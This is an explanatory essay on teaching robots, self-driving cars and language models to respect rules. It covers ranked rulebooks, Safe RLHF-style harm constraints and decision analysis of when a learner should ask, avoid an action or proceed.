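In July 2025, a Tesla ran a stop sign in New Jersey and hit another car, killing its driver. Electrek's *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* (2026) matched the crash to a report in which Tesla confirmed that a driver-assistance system was engaged. This crash is even harder to interpret because the public record does not show whether the system was FSD or the simpler Autopilot, or why the car failed to stop.

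### Ranking rules instead of pricing them

Engineers can also keep traffic rules out of the learned reward. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, describe a method they used for self-driving cars at the company nuTonomy. Each rule scores every possible drive by how badly the drive violates it, and the engineers rank the rules by priority. When the ranking is complete, the car compares two drives on the most important rule where they differ and ignores all lower rules.

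Suppose a car's priorities are, in order, to avoid hitting people, to obey signs and lane markings, and to save time. The car stops fully at a stop sign however late its passenger is, because no amount of time saved can make up for breaking the rule. But it crosses a solid line to avoid a child who has run into the road. The lane rule gives way, as many human rules should, but only to a more important rule.

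The ranking can also be partial. If nobody has decided which of two rules matters more, and two drives each do better on a different rule, the rulebook doesn't rank one drive above the other. Engineers can later add priorities for a particular country without undoing those already in place.

*Rule-Based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues, 2021) presents a controller that relaxes rules in order of priority, starting with the least important, when no way of driving can satisfy them all.

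If a strict ranking puts avoiding any added risk of hitting someone ahead of avoiding delay, the car may never leave its parking space. Designers therefore have to decide how small a risk to treat as zero. That decision still trades safety against time, but they make it in advance and can write it down.

A single reward function can represent a ranking of rules. With three rules that a drive either keeps or breaks, penalties of 4, 2 and 1 are enough, because the penalty for breaking the most important rule exceeds the other two combined. *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles* (Veer, Leung and colleagues, 2022) uses this idea to let a car plan with ordinary optimisation tools and still respect the ranking. These penalties work because engineers derived them from the ranking, whereas the 1.41 units for a rolling stop came from how often people ignored the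 sign. The reward a drive can gain must also be capped, because if every second saved added more reward, enough seconds would outweigh the top penalty.

In *The Reasonable Crowd*, Helou, Dusi and colleagues (2021) tested how well a ranking of driving rules matches people's views of good driving. They showed people pairs of drives through 92 traffic scenarios and asked which they preferred. They then compared a rulebook that experts had written beforehand with models trained on the answers, all using the same 14 rules. The rulebook predicted people's choices somewhat less well than the best trained models, which the researchers considered an acceptable loss for a model that people can read. I think the gap matters less than the comparison suggests, because people who prefer a quick drive may prefer one that breaks a rule.

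### One score for a language model's answers

The same problem arises when developers train language models on human judgements. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare two answers to a question and pick the better one. A reward model learns a score that predicts their choices, and the language model then learns to produce answers with high scores.

A rater who has to pick one answer weighs everything together, including how useful each answer is and whether it breaks a rule. Suppose raters choose a refusal over a mildly useful but forbidden answer 88 percent of the time. In the noisily rational model with β at 1, the refusal then scores 2 units higher. If another forbidden answer is 3 units more useful than the first, the model predicts that raters will choose it over the refusal 73 percent of the time. Raters may never have seen such an answer and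 might have rejected it however useful it was, but the single score cannot represent that.

### Two questions for the raters

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) separated judgements of helpfulness from judgements of harm. Raters said which of two answers was more helpful, leaving harm aside, and then which was more harmful. They also labelled each answer as safe or unsafe, using 14 categories of harm. One model learned a reward from the helpfulness judgements, and another learned a cost from the harm judgements.

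A learner can't tell from comparisons alone where harm begins, just as it can't tell from behaviour whether a constant has been added to every reward. The safe and unsafe labels set the threshold at zero, with harmful answers scoring above it and safe ones below.

Training then looks for the highest average reward that keeps the average cost within a limit. It does this by maximising

reward − λ × cost

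where λ is a multiplier that rises while the average cost is over the limit and falls when it is under. Dai and colleagues also tried fixed multipliers. Low ones let harmful answers through, and high ones sacrificed helpfulness.

They applied three rounds of this training to Alpaca-7B, a small model even by 2023 standards. The share of harmful answers to their test questions fell from 53.08 percent to 2.45 percent, and raters also found the answers more helpful. The method worked on that model, but we can't judge the safety of current models from these results.

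### Is a learned cost still a price?

Once training settles on a value of λ, the model maximises a single score that subtracts λ units of helpfulness for each unit of harm, so a sufficiently helpful answer can still score well despite its harm. Training adjusts λ only to the questions it uses. On other questions, the gain in helpfulness may exceed the penalty for harm, as it does when a robot moves to a new site.

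The limit also applies to an average. Suppose a model answers one question very safely, with a harm score of −4, and another harmfully, with a score of 3. The average is −0.5, which satisfies a limit of zero despite the harmful answer. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) address this in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* by giving no credit for extra safety. The −4 then counts as 0, and the average rises to 1.5. This exceeds the limit, so training has to correct the harmful answer.

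Two methods from 2025 address other parts of the objection. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues train a model to meet a deliberately pessimistic version of the limit, then test it on held-back data. A model that passes keeps to the limit with a probability chosen in advance, though the limit is still an average and the guarantee covers only questions like those in the test.

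*SafeDPO*, by Kim and colleagues, comes closer to ranking safety above helpfulness. It learns directly from pairs of answers, without separate reward and cost models. If raters found an unsafe answer more helpful than a safe one, the method swaps the two so that the safe answer counts as better. Helpfulness then decides only between answers that are both safe or both unsafe, and no amount of it in the training data can make up for being unsafe. A network trained on those data may still give unsafe answers to unfamiliar questions.

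All these methods can still turn a rater's taste into a limit, for example if someone labels a joke unsafe because they find it distasteful. Asking two questions helps only if raters answer them separately. The list of 14 categories makes that more likely because it tells raters which rules to apply, but those rules come from the researchers who wrote the list.

Developers have also started to state in writing which rules a model may not weigh against other considerations. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, contains a short list of hard constraints, such as never helping to create weapons capable of mass casualties. The model should treat these as limits on what it may do, however good the argument for an exception seems, and use its judgement about most other things. Testers could gradually strengthen the case for a forbidden answer, as with the courier's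 bonuses, and look for signs that training has produced only a very strong preference.

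## What should a learner do while it cannot tell?

A learner that can't tell why an action is missing from the demonstrations should compare how much harm each mistake would do, and ask someone when asking is less trouble than the mistakes it would prevent. Until it has an answer, it should usually avoid the action, because breaking a rule tends to do more harm than working around an action that was allowed. The answer often shows whether the action is safe but not why the demonstrator avoided it.

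### Cross, go round or ask

Suppose the robot that takes over the courier's deliveries assigns a probability of 30 percent to a ban, 30 percent to a dislike and 40 percent to a habit. Crossing loses 100 units if there is a ban, and 5 if the courier disliked crossing for a reason that still applies to a robot, such as mud on the lobby floor. If she walked round only out of habit, crossing has no penalty and the detour wastes 10 units. Asking loses 1 unit, and we assume for now that the reply always reveals the true reason.

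| | If there is a ban (30 percent) | If she disliked it (30 percent) | If it was habit (40 percent) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross | 100 | 5 | 0 | 31.5 |
| Go round | 0 | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| Ask, then choose | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Habit is the most likely explanation, so a robot that acted only on the most likely explanation would cross, which is by far the worst choice. Crossing once to see whether anyone objects would also produce evidence, but it has the same expected loss of 31.5.

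The expected loss from going round is 10 units times the chance that the cause was habit. When that chance is below 10 percent, going round loses less than asking, so the robot should go round without asking. It should also not ask when it is almost certain that the cause was habit. For example, if it has ruled out a dislike, it should cross without asking once the chance of a ban is below 1 percent.

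These thresholds apply to a single trip, but an answer about the lawn stays useful until the rule changes. Over 30 trips, the expected loss from always going round is 300 units times the chance of habit, so asking once loses less as long as that chance is above about one in 300. A robot that makes the same delivery every day should therefore nearly always ask. The loss from asking has to include the trouble it causes, and *Active Robot Curriculum Learning from Online Human Demonstrations* (2025) mentions methods that count the demonstrator's time, effort and recovery from failures.

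### When the reply may be wrong

Suppose the robot asks a receptionist, who says "go ahead" or "keep off" and is equally likely to be wrong whichever answer is correct. The penalty for going round without asking is still 4 units.

| Share of replies that are right | Best choice after "go ahead" | Expected cost of asking |
|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | Cross | 1 |
| 95 percent | Cross | 2.78 |
| 90 percent | Cross | 4.55 |
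| 80 percent | Go round anyway | 5 |

Asking is worthwhile only if the receptionist is right at least 92 percent of the time. Below about 89 percent, the robot should go round no matter what she answers, so asking would not change what it does.

Wrong permissions do more harm than wrong refusals. Asking the receptionist leads to a loss of 1.4 units if she refuses one harmless request in ten but never wrongly gives permission, and 4.15 units if she permits one harmful crossing in ten but never wrongly refuses. Someone who says no when unsure is therefore a much better person to ask than someone who says yes to be polite.

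A second opinion can make up for an unreliable source. Suppose two receptionists are each right 90 percent of the time. If the robot asks the second only after the first says "go ahead", and crosses only if both agree, the expected loss is about 2.5. This assumes their mistakes are independent, which they may not be if both receptionists are going only by having seen couriers use the path.

Unreliable replies also make the choice of question more important. In the simulations of *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026), noise increased both the number of questions a learner needed and the relative advantage of choosing them well.

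### Choosing tasks for the demonstrator

A learner that can choose the demonstrator's tasks can measure how strongly something holds her back. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) divides a person's reward into a known part specific to the task and an unknown part she brings to every task. The learner varies the known part and watches what the person does.

Suppose the courier's only gain from crossing is a bonus, and her reluctance is worth between 0 and 16 units. She refuses a bonus of 8, so her reluctance is above 8. She then accepts 12, accepts 10 and refuses 9. These four trips narrow the range to between 9 and 10, and each further trip would halve it.

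In the proof, each demonstration tests every place at once, so four are enough to estimate all the unknown values to within 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1. The guarantee is much weaker if the learner has to take tasks as they come. With ten unknown values, it allows up to about 1,065 mistakes that each lose more than 0.1. Both results assume the person always takes the best action, so a less consistent courier would have to face each bonus several times.

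The search measures how strong the courier's reluctance is, but not its cause. Amin and colleagues put moral and legal principles into the same unknown reward as health and money, and assume that this reward has a maximum size. A ban and a habit would therefore both look like a reluctance that a large enough payment could overcome. If there is a ban, the search would also involve paying the courier to break it.

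A learner can find out where a forbidden area ends by requesting demonstrations of other tasks. In *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, Qiu, Chiu and Chou (2025) choose start and goal points that force a demonstrator to travel close to an uncertain boundary.

1. The learner fits a statistical model to the demonstrations it has. The model estimates where the boundary lies and how uncertain that estimate is at each point.
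2. It draws several plausible boundaries from the model and finds the most uncertain point on each.
3. It picks a start and a goal near that point, so that the shortest permitted route is likely to touch the boundary there.
4. It adds the new demonstration to its data and starts again.

Qiu and colleagues compared this with choosing start and goal points at random. With a simulated wheeled robot and three sets of obstacles, their method misjudged at most 0.44 percent of 2,500 test points, while random choice misjudged between 0.88 and 5.08 percent. With a simulated quadcopter, the error was 0.81 percent for their method and 5.77 percent for random choice. Their method also did better on a robot arm, in simulation and in reality, but the researchers gave no accuracy figures for the arm because its seven-dimensional space is hard to sample.

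The demonstrations in Qiu and colleagues' experiments were computed solutions to a known problem, and the constraints were obstacles, so nobody's tastes or routines were involved. A learner using their method with the courier would propose deliveries whose shortest route crosses a corner of the lawn. She has no routine for these errands, so if she keeps off the grass on a dozen of them, her old route to the office can't be the reason, although a general habit of staying on paths could be.

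### Asking for permission, comparisons and reasons

Asking for permission may be simpler. In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018) describe a robot that must turn off a switch in an office. It doesn't know whether it may dirty the carpet, move the boxes or open the doors, so it treats each change as forbidden until the user allows it. It leaves out questions that couldn't affect its plan, such as whether it may open a door that no good route uses. From the rest, it picks the few that keep its worst possible regret low, where regret is how much better it could have done by asking something else. In their simulations, asking rarely helped when the user was very unlikely to say yes. Similarly, asking about the lawn is a waste when habit is very unlikely.

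Sometimes the robot knows of no permitted route. Suppose roadworks close the path, and both remaining routes go through a gate, after which one crosses the lawn and the other crosses the car park. The robot estimates a 50 percent chance that the gate is permitted, and 60 percent each for the lawn and the car park. If it starts by asking about the lawn, because a yes is more likely there, it needs 2.24 questions on average to find a permitted route or establish that none exists. If it starts with the gate, it needs only 1.7, because a refusal there rules out both routes. These numbers come from an example in *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, by Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020). The paper's methods for choosing questions came close to the minimum number of questions in simulated grids.

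Both papers assume the user's answers are correct, and each answer indicates only whether a change is allowed. The user may refuse a change because of a rule or because of her own taste. A refusal based only on taste may no longer apply once the robot works for someone else.

Permission from the lawn's owner rules out a ban but does not separate a dislike from a habit. With the original numbers and reliable replies, the robot should cross if the owner agrees, and asking only the owner has an expected loss of 2.5. If the robot then asks the courier whether she would mind, the expected loss falls to 1.7, even with another unit added for the second question.

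A learner can also ask people to compare two movements. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, note that people teaching a robot can't attend to everything. Someone showing it how to carry coffee might keep it well away from a laptop but overlook how close it gets to people. Their method identifies the neglected features, shows the person two movements that differ in them, and tells her what to look at before she chooses. In simulation, focusing the questions this way did up to 30.8 percent better than a standard method when there were few questions. In a user study, focusing the questions and explaining what to look at each improved what the robot learned, and doing both worked better than either alone.

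*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) studies a related approach, in which the robot names the neglected feature and asks for new demonstrations. Merker and colleagues object that this puts the burden back on someone who has already struggled to show that feature.

Comparisons show how much each feature matters to the person but not why it matters. Merker and colleagues also use a language model to estimate which features are irrelevant to the task, and their method assumes that those features hardly matter. The language model could easily judge a local rule about a lawn irrelevant to delivering parcels, and the robot would then be unlikely to ask about it.

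Even a verbal instruction can be ambiguous. *Norms emerge through iterated learning* uses the example "Don't dax!", where "dax" is an invented verb. This could be advice, like "Don't approach rattlesnakes", or a rule, like "Don't hit your brother". If the courier says "Don't cross the lawn", she may mean that the owner forbids it or that the grass is wet. The robot could ask whether she would cross if the grass were dry, and whether she would cross if the owner agreed.

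| Query | What it can settle | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Offer the courier larger bonuses for crossing | How strongly something holds her back | Whether that is a ban, a dislike or a habit |
| Give her new errands near the lawn | Which parts she avoids, and whether her old route explains it | Whether a ban or a dislike explains the rest |
| Ask her to compare two trips | How much the grass matters to her | Whether it matters because of a rule |
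| Ask the owner for permission | Whether crossing is banned | Whether she disliked it or had a habit |
| Ask her what would change her mind | What she believes her reason is | Whether she is right about it |

### Avoid what is unseen, or allow what is not banned?

Until somebody answers, the robot needs a default policy. It could avoid everything the demonstrators didn't do, or allow everything it doesn't know to be banned.

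People tend to assume that an action the rules don't mention is forbidden if they learned the rules as permissions, and allowed if they learned them as prohibitions. Stegall, Mikhail and colleagues (2023), in *Underdetermination and Obligation Rules*, told 80 adults about a farm where mice have only two rules. Some read that mice may visit the red barn and the yellow barn, and others that mice must not visit them. All then rated whether a mouse may visit the green barn, on a scale from 1 (not permissible) to 6 (permissible). The average was 1.93 after two permissions and 5.74 after two prohibitions. Young children may be stricter, since *Reasoning Beyond Explicit Rules* (2026) found that those taught prohibitions stayed restrictive about new actions until the age of five.

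A demonstration resembles a permission, because it shows something that a person may apparently do, but it is weaker evidence that everything else is forbidden. The usual explanation for the adults' answers is that they expect a teacher to choose the most informative rules. If mice could go almost anywhere, a helpful teacher would list the few forbidden barns instead of two permitted ones. A courier doing her job doesn't choose her routes to show what is allowed, so a learner can't draw the same conclusion about the places missing from her trips.

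A robot that avoids everything unseen may take needless detours or have no way to do its task. In the office example, it could always stay where it is, which is safe but useless. Lindner and colleagues' safe set is less restrictive, because it also allows mixtures of what the demonstrators did.

If a robot is allowed to do anything not known to be banned, it will break rules nobody told it about. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (2022) gives the example of a robot that pushes a box across a rug and dirties it, because its model of the task doesn't include the damage. The robot isn't uncertain about the rug, so it has no reason to ask. A list of things to leave unchanged wouldn't help if it omitted the rug. Copying only the routes people had used for moving boxes would protect the rug.

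If we leave dislikes aside, a short calculation shows which default is cheaper. Avoiding an action costs less than taking it when

chance of a ban > cost of avoiding / (cost of avoiding + cost of breaking the ban)

If a detour counts as a loss of 10 units and a violation as a loss of 100, the robot should avoid the action when the chance of a ban is above about 9 percent. If the loss from a violation is only 10, the threshold is 50 percent, and if it is 10,000, the threshold is 0.1 percent. The robot therefore shouldn't apply one default to everything. It could try an unfamiliar door that it can close again, but leave an unfamiliar valve alone. People seem to make a similar distinction. Participants in the experiments in *Unspoken Rules* leaned towards assuming that unmentioned actions were allowed, but less so when an action could do harm.

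### What to record with a demonstration

People who collect demonstrations could answer many of these questions in advance by recording more than the demonstrator's actions. Most of the suggestions in the table have not been tested, and most of the existing tests were done in other settings.

| What to record | What it would help to show | Tested or proposed |
|---|---|---|
| The options open at the time | Whether she could have crossed and knew that she could | Proposal |
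| Her stated reason for passing up an option | Which explanation she would give herself | Proposal, although psychologists have tested how accurate such reasons are |
| Known rules, with their exceptions and who can change them | Whether a ban already explains the absence | Engineers have tested planners that use written rules, but adding rules to recordings is a proposal |
| Corrections, and the grounds for them | What she objects to and why | Amin and colleagues proved a guarantee for corrections, and recording the grounds is a proposal |
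| Trips with the usual routine disrupted | Whether a habit explains the absence | Psychologists have tested disruptions on people, but including them in robot demonstrations is a proposal |

Recording the options is useful because a demonstration doesn't contain them. *Watch, Infer, Coordinate* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies pairs of simulated robots that carry an object together, where one has a hidden fault such as a slow joint. If that robot never makes some movement, it may be unable to, or the task may not require it. The method uses the way the other robot compensates as a source of clues. A courier working alone leaves no such clues, but a note that the lawn was dry, open and wide enough for her trolley would rule out some physical explanations.

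A person's stated reason is useful mainly as a hypothesis to check, because people tend to overlook their own habits, as they did in the coffee study. It may help to ask soon after the trip and to name one specific alternative, as in "Why didn't you cross the lawn?"

Notes about rules should include the source of each rule. From "No walking on the grass, says the owner", an engineer can see who could give permission, while "keep off the grass" could be advice. If someone has checked and found no rule, the notes should include that too, because a blank entry could mean that there is no rule or that nobody looked.

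When a person corrects a robot, Amin and colleagues recommend that she take over from the exact state in which it went wrong. If she started from the beginning, she might never reach that state and so might not show what to do there. Their guarantee assumes that she can recognise every seriously wrong action. She could also say whether the robot broke a rule or did something she disliked, which the movement alone wouldn't show.

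Disrupted trips take the most planning. A collector could get the owner's permission for the courier to cross, give her waterproof boots, and close the path for a week. Ideally, the collector would make these changes one at a time, on random dates, so that a change in the weather is less likely to explain the result. The recordings should include the courier's first trips after each change.
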